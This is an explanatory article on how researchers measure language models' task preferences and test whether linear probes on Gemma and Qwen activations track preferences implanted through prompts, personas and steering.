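# Implanted preferences in language models and whether probes detect them

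## How a model's preferences and activations are measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When given a choice between two tasks, a model reliably picks some kinds of task and avoids others, and in this limited sense it has preferences. A natural preference is one the model shows without an experimenter adding a prompt, training or anything else to create it. An implanted preference is one an experimenter deliberately gave the model, so the experimenter knows what it is.

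Implanted preferences are useful for testing probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's internal state to estimate how much it favours a task. A researcher can fit a probe to a model's ordinary likes and dislikes, tell the model that it adores cheese, and then check whether the probe's score for a cheese task goes up. Much of the evidence on this comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies two models whose weights anyone can download, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

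### Revealed preference

The measurement starts with a prompt containing two tasks. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, the prompt opens with "You will be given two tasks. Choose one and complete it." The model must begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then do the task it named. The tasks include competition maths, questions that real users typed into ChatGPT, and requests for help with crimes. A single choice is weak evidence of what the model prefers, because the model samples its words with some randomness. Its revealed preference is what it reliably chooses over many trials. The term comes from economics, where researchers infer what buyers want from what they buy.

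Developers also call the human ratings used in training "preferences". People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their marks, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. These ratings record what people like about the model's answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) warns against mistaking a reward model for the language model's own values.

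A stated preference is what the model says it likes, for instance when someone asks it to rate a task from bad to good. Stated and revealed preferences are not sharply distinct. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and have it answer "A" or "B". They describe their method as mostly measuring stated preferences, because nothing happens as a result of the answer. Gilg and colleagues have the model choose which task to complete, so its choice has a slight consequence.

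### From choices to utilities

A long list of choices is awkward to compare with anything inside a network, so researchers turn it into one number per option, a utility. Mazeika and colleagues supplied the method that the probe work uses. They took over a model of noisy choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model each option's value wobbles: every time the option comes up, its value is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, which gives

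P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The earlier report on Gemma uses a simpler form, with the denominator fixed at 1:

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

If a request for a cheese recipe has utility 0.2 and a request for a short summary has utility 0.7, the gap is −0.5. Φ(−0.5) is about 0.31, so the model should pick the recipe in about 31% of trials. If something then raises the recipe's utility by 1.5 and leaves the summary's unchanged, the gap becomes +1.0 and the choice rate rises to about 84%. The same increase has much less effect on a task that is already well ahead. Raising the gap from 2.0 to 3.5 moves the rate from about 98% to just under 100%. An implant that favours something the model already strongly prefers will therefore barely change its choices.

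The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing and the zero point is arbitrary. Where the variances are free, the scale is arbitrary too. Gilg and colleagues therefore standardise utilities before comparing average scores from two conditions.

To fit the utilities, a computer searches for the values of μ that make the model's actual choices most probable. It does not need every pair, since a pool of 6,000 tasks (the size Gilg and colleagues used) contains about 18 million. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every option appears in the same number of pairs. They fit the utilities, add pairs whose options have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit again. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that utilities fitted from about 15 comparisons per task correlated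 at 0.94 with those from three reruns under different random seeds, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that when two options were nearly tied, GPT-4o often answered "A" regardless of which option was in that position, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer. They therefore ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers, which gives a 50–50 split if the model picks the same letter both times. Averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting unseen choices. Gilg and colleagues randomise the order instead.

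When a model must answer with a single token, its utilities can be measured more directly. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probability of each answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule for converting logits into probabilities is exactly the conditional logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972, so the logits of the answer labels can serve as utilities.

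### How far to trust the numbers

Whether utilities can describe a model's preferences depends on how coherent its choices are. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models' preferences among 500 briefly described possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike. They counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle fell below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or reworded them. In open-ended questions, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

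Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in models as they grow, but the cycle counts alone are not enough to support that conclusion. A model that always chose the shorter of two tasks would also produce no cycles. Coherence is good evidence that a single ranking underlies the choices, but it doesn't show what property the ranking is based on.

The format of the question also matters. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently by nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had the same model compare every pair of 11 countries from that analysis on two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons. Khan and colleagues infer that such answers are largely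 products of the format. Another possible explanation is that training has taught GPT-4o to answer neutrally about the worth of lives, so its preferences show only when it has no neutral option. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Khan and colleagues say that it does not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) later supported the same conclusion with 24 models. It compared how the models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked outright and when choosing between actions in a dilemma. Letting the models abstain from the outright question removed weak preferences and made the two rankings agree more. In Llama-3.1-405B, agreement rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so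 few decisive choices remained. Some of the precision of a forced-choice ranking probably comes from requiring the model to choose.

Bias from the format is a less serious problem for work on implants, because the experimenter measures the same pairs in the same format with and without the implant. Any bias that the format adds equally to both measurements cancels out in the difference between them. The bias does not fully cancel if the implant changes how the model handles the format, for example by making it refuse more often.

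A utility can also predict a model's choices very well without predicting whether the model will work harder for the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is no better than chance, whereas work done when the models were simply urged to do well won 76.8%.

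### Activations and linear probes

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to the numbers in that list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, each vector has 5,376 entries. The network has 62 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 6,200 vectors. A probe uses one vector per task, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a token.

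The choice of token matters because a token's activation can depend only on that token and those before it, so the activation at the first word of a request cannot reflect the rest. Gilg and colleagues use the activation at a special token that closes the user's turn (in Qwen, the last token before the reply), where the network has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. They tried several positions and layers and kept those that predicted best on held-out tasks. The prompt at this stage contains only one task, so the prediction cannot draw on information about the alternative.

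A linear probe is a weighted sum:

predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.4, 0.1, −0.6) and the constant is 0.1, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation moves along it. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector when the probe is trained on the utilities of the model's default character.

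They had 4,000 tasks from which to learn 5,376 weights. With more weights than examples, an ordinary least-squares fit can match every training utility exactly, noise included, and then do badly on new tasks. Ridge regression guards against this by minimising

Σ (μi − w·xi − b)² + α‖w‖²

in which the second term penalises large weights and α sets the size of the penalty. Gilg and colleagues chose α on 1,000 further tasks and kept another 1,000 for testing.

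Pearson's r, the correlation coefficient, is one of two measures of how well a probe does. It is 1 when predictions and measured utilities lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Shifts and changes of scale do not affect r, which suits utilities because their zero point is arbitrary. But this also means that r would not change if an implant raised the probe's score for every task by the same amount. When computed over a large pool of tasks, r is also of little use for assessing an implant that concerns only a handful of them.

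Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the higher score to the task that the model chose. Guessing scores 50%. Even perfect utilities fall short of 100% when the test uses single choices, because the model is inconsistent. When two tasks' utilities differ by 0.5, it chooses the lower-ranked one 31% of the time. Pairwise accuracy and r can look far apart for the same probe, as with the first Gemma probe, which had an r of 0.86 and a pairwise accuracy of 77%.

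### Personas, routes and ground truth

A model's choices depend on its persona, the character it is playing. The default persona is the Assistant, which Gilg and colleagues obtain by adding no persona prompt. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." before the tasks made little difference, as Gemma's utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it. But a paragraph that casts the model as a mathematician with no patience for creative writing produces a quite different ranking of tasks. "Gemma prefers maths" is therefore a claim about Gemma in a particular role.

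Experimenters implant preferences in three ways. The simplest is through the prompt, which can state one preference ("You adore cheese") or describe a whole persona. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, so the preference persists without any instruction. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small, low-rank change to them. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a small Llama model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The third is activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged.

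An implanted preference has a known ground truth, which a natural preference lacks. A model's choices are the only record of its natural preferences, and the researcher fits the probe to those same choices. If the probe scores maths problems highly, it may be tracking the model's liking for maths or just the presence of maths, and the two are hard to distinguish in ordinary data because they occur together. An implant can change the preference while the task text stays the same. With "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", the experimenter knows for which tasks the preference should change and in which direction. A probe that responds only to a task's topic will give the same score under both prompts.

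Implanting a known preference can also test the behavioural measurement. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained a target utility function into an open-source model at two known levels of risk aversion. The paper's estimator recovered both levels from the model's choices on menus of options that were not in its training data.

Experimenters know which preference they tried to implant, but the model may not have adopted it. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) containing the model's own stated ranking of the 16 values. In many models, and consistently in the Claude family, the choices then agreed with that ranking less than before. Experimenters therefore need to check first that the two-task choices show a change in the utilities, because without one, a probe that doesn't respond to the implant hasn't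 failed to detect anything.

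## What a probe trained on natural preferences reads

A probe can predict a model's ordinary choices from two kinds of information. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it encodes what the thing is like. That an ice cream is good is evaluative, and that it is cold is descriptive. A probe that had learned only to detect mathematics would be using a descriptive property, but its scores would look like a measure of preference because Gemma likes mathematics.

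A purely descriptive probe can predict ordinary choices very well. Suppose half of the tasks are harmless, with utilities averaging +1, and half are harmful, with utilities averaging −1, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.5. A formula that outputs +1 for every harmless task and −1 for every harmful one gives no information about which harmless tasks the model likes best, but its correlation with the utilities is still 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89.

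Gilg and colleagues therefore require more than prediction before they call a direction evaluative. They set three conditions:

1. The direction predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
2. The score for a given task changes when the model's valuation of that task changes.
3. Steering along the direction changes what the model chooses.

A mathematics detector can meet the requirement to predict preferences, but it fails the requirement to change when preferences change, because a task is still mathematics after a prompt has made the model dislike mathematics. The causal requirement excludes information that the network carries but doesn't use when it chooses. In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, its author explains that he avoided the more familiar word "valence" because it would add assumptions.

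Part of the motive for this work is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that count morally. Gilg and colleagues argue that a model with evaluative representations that help cause its choices meets a necessary condition for having such interests under several prominent theories. This leaves open whether any model meets the other conditions.

### From 6,000 tasks to one direction

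Gilg and colleagues drew their 6,000 tasks from five public collections:

- WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT
- Alpaca, a set of short instructions
- MATH, a set of competition problems
- BailBench, whose requests tend to make models refuse
- STRESS-TEST, whose requests set one value against another

They used only the requests, not any reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as coding and fiction. As a check, Gemini also classified 2,822 of the tasks and agreed with Claude on 88.2% of them.

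The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 of the tasks, set the ridge penalty on another 1,000, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices, so noise from the training round could not leak into the test.

On Gemma, the three token positions tried at the boundary between the request and the reply, including the token that closes the user's turn, gave correlations within 0.01 of one another. Averaging the activations over the words of the task did visibly worse. Varying the penalty from 1,000 to about 21,500 changed the validation r by less than 0.01. Other kinds of probe were not tried.

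The layer mattered more. On Gemma, a probe at layer 2 reached an r of about 0.6. The correlation then rose smoothly and levelled off between layers 26 and 35. The main probe uses layer 32. After two of 62 layers the network has done very little processing, so fairly superficial features of a request must predict a good part of its utility, and r should be interpreted with that in mind. Probes from the early layers are also nearly perpendicular to those from the later layers, and they work poorly when applied there. From about layer 26 onwards, the probes point in similar directions and a probe trained at one layer works at another.

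### Held-out tasks, held-out topics and true statements

On tasks it had not seen, the probe reached an r of 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. Squaring r shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for about 75% of the variation in utilities for Gemma and 89% for Qwen. (The methods section of Gilg and colleagues describes 1,000 test tasks and an appendix describes 4,000, but either number is enough to estimate these correlations to within about 0.02.) *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found an r of 0.915 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It also reports that the fitted utilities themselves can match only about 87% of the choices, so the first Gemma probe's 77% pairwise accuracy is better compared with that figure than with 100%.

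To test whether the probe was only detecting topics, Gilg and colleagues trained it on 13 topics and applied it to the fourteenth, repeating this until each topic had been left out once. The correlation fell only to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen. A probe that had learned only labels such as "this is mathematics" would have no basis for scoring a topic absent from its training data, so this result rules out the simplest descriptive explanation.

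Leaving a topic out of training doesn't stop the probe from relying on descriptions that apply across topics. The topics in the earlier Gemma report include harmful requests, security and legal matters, attempts to manipulate a model, and sensitive creative writing. If a researcher leaves out harmful requests, the probe can still learn from the neighbouring topics that the model avoids anything that sounds illegal. Gilg and colleagues also pool the predictions for all the topics before they compute r. A probe can therefore score well by getting each topic's average roughly right, even if it orders the tasks within a topic poorly.

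The source of a task is another possible cue, because each collection of tasks has its own style of wording. Competition problems come from one collection, and many of the harmful requests come from another. Refitting the probe without a whole collection guards against this better than refitting it without a topic, because it removes the style along with the subject. It still can't rule out a descriptive cue that several collections share.

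Noisy utilities can also distort a held-out-topic test. On GPT-OSS-120B, the probe predicted safety-related topics better when they were left out of its training data. The earlier report's explanation is that training on these topics added noise, because the model refused roughly a quarter to a third of the requests in them, which probably made their utilities unreliable. A small drop on a held-out topic therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the probe relied on that topic.

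Gilg and colleagues also tested the probe on material far from its training data, using short commonsense claims from a collection called CREAK. They kept 500 true and 500 false claims that both models had judged correctly three times out of three. In one version the user asks the model to say the claim, and in another the claim appears as the model's own answer to a question. They measured how well the probe separated true from false claims using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. It was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random claim from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

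Nobody had trained the probe to recognise truth, so this much generalisation is surprising. An evaluative direction would explain it if the Assistant prefers saying true things to false ones. But false claims are also less plausible as text, and a direction that responded to plausibility might separate true claims from false ones equally well.

A reader commenting on the forum report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raised a related objection, that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the model's answer. The author replied that each score comes from a prompt containing a single task. But that prompt also asks the model to do the task, and the activation just before the reply may carry information about whether the model is about to comply or refuse. A probe could use that information to predict many choices without tracking how favourable the task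 is.

### How much a text encoder can predict

A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into one vector, usually to search for similar passages. It doesn't choose between tasks, which makes it a useful comparison. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the same utilities from an encoder's vectors for the same tasks, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations beat this baseline on both r and pairwise accuracy, and their lead grew when the test used held-out topics.

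The size of that lead depends heavily on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has only 22 million parameters and reached an r of 0.35 on held-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. A commenter pointed out that this was hardly a fair baseline for a model with 27 billion parameters and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. When the author tried it, it came close to the 0.63 of a probe on Gemma's pre-trained version. Changing the encoder thus raised the share of variation in Gemma's utilities that wording seemed to explain from about 12% to nearly 40%, and a still better encoder might raise it further.

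The baseline has a second weakness, which Gilg and colleagues acknowledge. They trained the encoder probe on the model's utilities, so it will use any evaluative information in the encoder's vectors. The vectors may well contain some, because people's writing is full of approval and disapproval, and features that track these are useful for modelling language. The encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a language model adapted for embedding, so it may retain such features.

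The encoder's results are consistent with this. It separated true from false claims about as well as the preference vector did, so the truth result alone cannot show that the preference vector is evaluative. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did. An instruction to lie reversed how the encoder probe ranked true and false claims.

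It is not obvious what "evaluative" would mean for an encoder, though. Under the definition above, an evaluative representation concerns what is favourable to the model in its current context, and an encoder has no options to choose between. It can represent facts about valuations, such as that people generally approve of what a text describes or that a prompt asks for lies, without valuing anything itself. So if the encoder probe does well, that shows that utilities are predictable from text, including whatever the text conveys about good and bad, but not that they are predictable from neutral features such as topic.

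Outperforming the encoder is also ambiguous evidence, because Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B are larger networks and may simply represent the task in more detail. Comparing them when the context changes is more informative. On Gemma, a prompt for a cruel persona reverses the preference vector's ranking of harmful and benign responses, while the encoder's ranking stays the same.

### What a base model's success implies

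A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. It doesn't have preferences the way the Assistant does. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* trained a probe on the activations of Gemma's base version and used it to predict the finished version's choices. The probe reached an r of 0.63 on held-out topics, so activations from a model without the Assistant's preferences account for about 40% of the variation in the Assistant's utilities. The finished model's own activations account for about 67%.

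One of the report's two explanations is that pre-training may teach a model to represent the values of the character it is writing, since this helps predict what that character will say. Later training could then reuse the same mechanism for the Assistant. On this account, base models have something close to evaluative representations, which belong to the characters they simulate.

Alternatively, a base model may have only complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with what the Assistant values. The report compares these to an animal's representation that some action leads to food. That representation would predict the animal's choices very well, but it describes a consequence of the action, not whether food is good. Training a model into an assistant might then turn such features into evaluative ones.

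The Qwen3 embedding result weakly supports the descriptive explanation. The text encoder came close to the base model's score, with a similar pattern across topics, so a good representation of the text could be enough to explain the base model's result. The support is weak because the encoder may share the base model's features.

The remaining gap, from 0.63 to 0.82, could reflect the Assistant's own valuations or a difference in which token each probe used. The gap was largest for safety-related topics, mathematics and coding, all areas that developers concentrate on after pre-training. But the probe on the finished model used a marker that opens the model's turn, while the probe on the base model used the last token of the prompt. In the comments on the forum report, the author suggests that later training may only teach a model to gather information about the request at such markers. The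 finished model would then give a better probe even if it represented nothing about its own preferences.

A commenter suggested a better comparison using two models with different preferences. Researchers would train probes on each model's activations to predict its own choices and the other model's choices. If one model represents text better, its activations should better predict both models' choices. If each model's activations are the better predictor of its own choices, the quality of the text representation can't explain both results. Suitable models are hard to find because, as the author notes, models tend to have similar preferences.

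### One direction or many

A probe's success does not mean that its direction is the only one that predicts utility. Gilg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing the direction that the probe had found. If w is the probe's weight vector and x is an activation, the version of x with that direction removed is

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

The new activations have no component along w, so a probe trained on them has to use another direction. The researchers then removed that direction too, trained a third probe, and so on, using Gemma's activations at layer 32.

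For new tasks from the same mixture of topics, r barely fell as Gilg and colleagues removed more directions. Many directions in Gemma's activations therefore predict utility when the training and test tasks are alike. But on held-out topics, the correlation collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that the first direction carries the part of the preference signal that generalises, and that the later ones encode topic-specific confounds.

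This is stronger evidence than the original r of 0.867, because it shows that a probe can easily reach a high r on familiar topics without finding anything general. A researcher who tested only on a random sample of the same tasks could not have distinguished the first direction from the later ones.

The interpretation of the later directions is less certain. Gilg and colleagues also applied the first three directions to activations under 20 persona prompts. The first predicted the personas' utilities with a median r of 0.58, and the second with a median r of 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive values but only 0.16 on those whose prompts explicitly reversed the default preferences. If the second direction were merely a confound tied to particular topics, it would be odd for it to do so well when the preferences change. But some of its success may come from tasks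 that the personas and the Assistant both like.

Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, not that it is unique. The direction also appears not to be necessary for choice, since removing it while Gemma runs hardly changes the model's choices.

### Why the default preferences are not enough

Every test on natural preferences has a limit that more data can't remove. If the weights are fixed and there is no added prompt, each task t has a single utility, so the utilities are a function of the text of the task:

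u = f(t)

A sufficiently detailed description of the text could also predict whatever a probe gets right about f. Held-out topics and stronger encoders make many such descriptions less plausible as explanations of the probe's success, but they can't exclude all of them, because the valuation never changes unless the text does.

With an implant c, the utility of a task t becomes f(t, c). A probe whose score depends only on t can't track how the utility changes with c. But when the implant is a prompt, c is also text, and a probe might still succeed by responding to how the words of the prompt relate to the words of the task.

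## Implanting one preference by stating it in the prompt

Gilg and colleagues used four designs to test whether their probe, without retraining, responds when a sentence such as "You adore cheese" comes before a task. Gemma has no separate system prompt, so the sentence goes at the start of the user's message. The activation at the end of that message can therefore reflect the sentence, the task and how the two relate.

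### The four designs

In the simplest design, the prompt states a preference about the subject of the task, so "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" comes before a task about cheese. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* lists eight subjects: cheese, cats, classical music, gardening, astronomy, cooking, ancient history and rainy weather. It describes them as new to the probe, although a pool with thousands of real user requests presumably includes some about cooking. Each subject has one positive prompt, one negative prompt and six tasks written for the experiment. The actual prompts are slightly longer than the cheese examples above, such as "You adore cats — you find feline behaviour endlessly fascinating".

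The conflict design keeps these statements but puts the subject in an unrelated type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. Gemma naturally prefers maths, so "You hate cheese" now conflicts with that preference.

The two prompts in each opposing pair mention the same subject and task type but reverse which one the model is supposed to like. For example, one prompt is "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and its partner is "You love math; you find cheese tedious". There are 24 combinations of subject and task type, with two prompts for each, which gives 48 conditions.

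The last design places the preference in a ten-sentence biography. The first nine sentences describe a neutral character and are the same in every version. The final sentence is "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull", or a statement about an unrelated hobby, collecting vintage postcards. The main comparison is between the fascinated and bored versions, because Gemma's preference for some of the target tasks is already so strong under the neutral biography that a stated interest can barely raise it.

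### Behavioural change and probe change

For each task t, the researchers compute two differences. The behavioural change is the difference that the statement makes to how often the model picks the task:

behavioural change = P(t chosen | statement) − P(t chosen | no statement)

The probe change is the difference it makes to the task's score:

probe change = w·x(statement + t) − w·x(t)

The probe's constant b cancels out. In the biography design, the bored version takes the place of "no statement".

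Suppose a request to explain how Gruyère is made has utility 0, and the model has to choose between it and each of three other tasks, with utilities −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Under the choice formula Φ(μA − μB), the model picks the Gruyère request 69%, 50% and 31% of the time, an average of 50%. If adding "You adore cheese" to the prompt raises the request's utility by 1, the rates become 93%, 84% and 69%, and the average rises to 82%, a behavioural change of +0.32. If the probe's score for the request also goes from 0.1 to 0.8, the probe change is +0.7. The two changes are in different units, so the researchers correlate them across many tasks and prompts.

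The example also shows a weakness of the behavioural measure. The model values the task with utility 0.5 exactly as much as before, but that task's win rate against the Gruyère request has fallen from 69% to 31%. A probe that scores each task on its own should not show this drop.

### How closely the probe follows the choices

On targeted tasks, which are about the subject of the statement, the two changes correlated at about 0.95 in the plain design. Gilg and colleagues report that this holds for both Gemma and Qwen. Over all tasks, including unrelated ones, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives a correlation of 0.65. Some decline is expected because most unrelated tasks hardly change, so noise makes up more of the differences. Some of the real differences are also of the kind that affected the task competing with the Gruyère request.

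The correlation of 0.95 mainly shows that the score moves in the right direction. It is weak evidence that bigger changes in choice come with bigger changes in score, because half of the prompts push choices up and half push them down. Suppose the behavioural change averages +0.4 under positive prompts and −0.4 under negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group. A score that rose by a fixed amount under every positive prompt and fell by the same amount under every negative one would still correlate with the behavioural change at 0.4/√(0.16 + 0.0225), or about 0.94.

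A stricter check repeats the whole preference measurement with the statement in the prompt. The earlier report fitted new utilities under each prompt and found that they correlated with the default utilities at only 0.11. The probe, applied to activations under the same prompts, predicted the new utilities with an r of 0.63 and a pairwise accuracy of 66%. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's default preferences would have had an r of about 0.11, so this one was clearly picking up something that the statements had changed. But it did less well than on ordinary tasks, where its r was 0.86.

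The 0.11 is surprising because hating cheese should not reorder a broad pool of tasks, most of which have nothing to do with cheese. This is probably because the pool consisted largely of the tasks written for the experiment. These are all harmless and probably close together in default utility, so a small change in utility, or just noise, could reorder them. If so, the low figure is partly due to the pool and overstates how thoroughly one sentence changes a model's preferences.

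On targeted tasks, the correlation between the two changes was 0.86 in the conflict design and 0.88 for the opposing pairs. The researchers also refitted utilities under these prompts. This time the default utilities still predicted fairly well, because Gemma still prefers maths when other things are equal, but the probe did better on both r and pairwise accuracy.

The biography design tests whether the probe can find the one task that the changed sentence is about. For each of 50 tasks, the researchers subtract the probe's score under the bored version from its score under the fascinated version, then rank the tasks by the difference. On Gemma, the target task came first in 36 of 40 comparisons, compared with the one in 50 expected from guessing. In the other four, it came second, behind a similar task. On Qwen, it came first in 26 of 28. Both misses involved the same competition maths problem,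 while the other maths target in the pool came first every time.

A ranking can put the right item first and still get the rest wrong. Pooled over all tasks and comparisons, the correlation was r = 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen.

### What the inference needs

Gilg and colleagues take these results as evidence that the preference vector is evaluative. The argument has five premises:

1. The statement changes which tasks the model chooses.
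2. The text of the task stays the same.
3. The probe's training data contained no statements of this kind, so the probe could not have learned that "You adore X" before a task about X goes with high utility.
4. The score changes in the same direction as the choices.
5. Nothing else that the statement changes would move the score in that way.

The experiments give good support to the premises about choices, task text and scores. The premise about training is true, but less helpful than it seems. A network that has read a great deal of text may already represent how well a task fits the preceding text, and the probe could have picked up that feature if it happened to correlate with the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues partly concede this. They think the direction is unlikely to track compliance because training included no persona prompts, but they call this an argument and not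 empirical evidence.

Most of the dispute is about the final premise. The simplest alternative explanation is topic match, in which the score responds to the fact that the prompt and the task both mention cheese. The negative statements rule this out as the main explanation. Suppose mentioning a subject adds m to the score of a matching task, and liking or disliking the subject adds or subtracts v. The positive statement then changes the score by m + v and the negative one by m − v. If the score responded only to topic match, v would be zero and both statements would move the score in the same direction. The biography comparison removes the effect of the overlap altogether, since (m + v) − (m − v) = 2v.

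Gilg and colleagues go further and argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to the changed sentence in the biography. That claim is too strong. "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" and "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull" have different meanings, and a probe that responds to what the text means could distinguish them. Gilg and colleagues are more careful in the appendix, where they acknowledge that these tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

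### A described taste

According to this objection, the probe responds to a fact about the text, which is that it describes someone who likes cheese. That would explain why the score rises with "adore" and falls with "hate". The encoder probe's score reversed under an instruction to lie, which shows that a score can respond to a prompt even in a network that makes no choices. For the utilities refitted under conflict prompts, Gilg and colleagues compared the probe with the Assistant's default utilities. An encoder given the same prompts would be a stronger baseline.

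A third-person control would test the objection more directly. The experimenter would write "My brother adores cheese" and change nothing else. If the model's choices stayed the same but the probe's score for cheese tasks rose, the probe would be tracking tastes described in the prompt. If neither changed, the objection would be much weaker. If both changed, the result would be largely inconclusive, because the model might have adopted the brother's taste.

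The cheese experiments have no such control, though it has made a difference in other work. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) added vectors for particular concepts to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The steered model also read a conversation with a fictional model and judged whether that model had an injected thought. At many layers, models reported an injection in the fictional model about as often as in themselves, although they had no evidence about the fictional model. Their apparent reports about their own states therefore reflected, at least partly, a more general tendency to report injections.

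In a closer case, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), models wrote about two "zones" with meaningless names. While a model dealt with one zone, Berg and Kaiser added a vector built from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. They then removed the vector and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, the vector reliably influenced the choice even when the visible text was identical. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and the models' predictions of what a third person would choose shifted equally. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models represented the state as a property of the zone, available to anyone choosing.

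If stated preferences work similarly, "someone adores cheese" might have much the same effect as "you adore cheese". This inference is tentative because the experiment used steering, not statements, and Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models in which the hidden effect was not robust. The finding also doesn't clearly support the descriptive interpretation. If a model represents a zone as good and picks it for that reason, the representation is evaluative in the relevant sense, even if the model would expect other people to like the zone too.

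Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the objection in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they fitted a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers, then replayed scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one conversation, the model ends up describing itself as a god. For questions on the subject of the conversation, the direction's scores inverted, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A science-fiction story, presented as a story, shifted the scores much less. A direction that responded to whatever the text described should have responded to the story too. The result concerns factuality, and nobody has shown that the preference vector behaves the same way, but it suggests that Gemma's activations differ between playing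 a role and only reading about one.

A representation can encode both a fact about the text and the model's preference, because what counts as evaluative depends on the current context. When the prompt tells the model that it is someone who adores cheese, and the model chooses accordingly, its representation of that character's taste may be its own current valuation. The objection that the probe detects a fact about the text rather than the model's preference succeeds only if the probe's score also follows tastes that don't influence the model's choices.

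### Preference or obedience

"You adore cheese" is phrased as a description, but a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an order to behave like a cheese lover. The model reliably picks cheese tasks either way, so its revealed preference is the same. The distinction matters for interpreting the probe, because the preference vector might encode how favourable a task is or how well the task fits the model's instructions.

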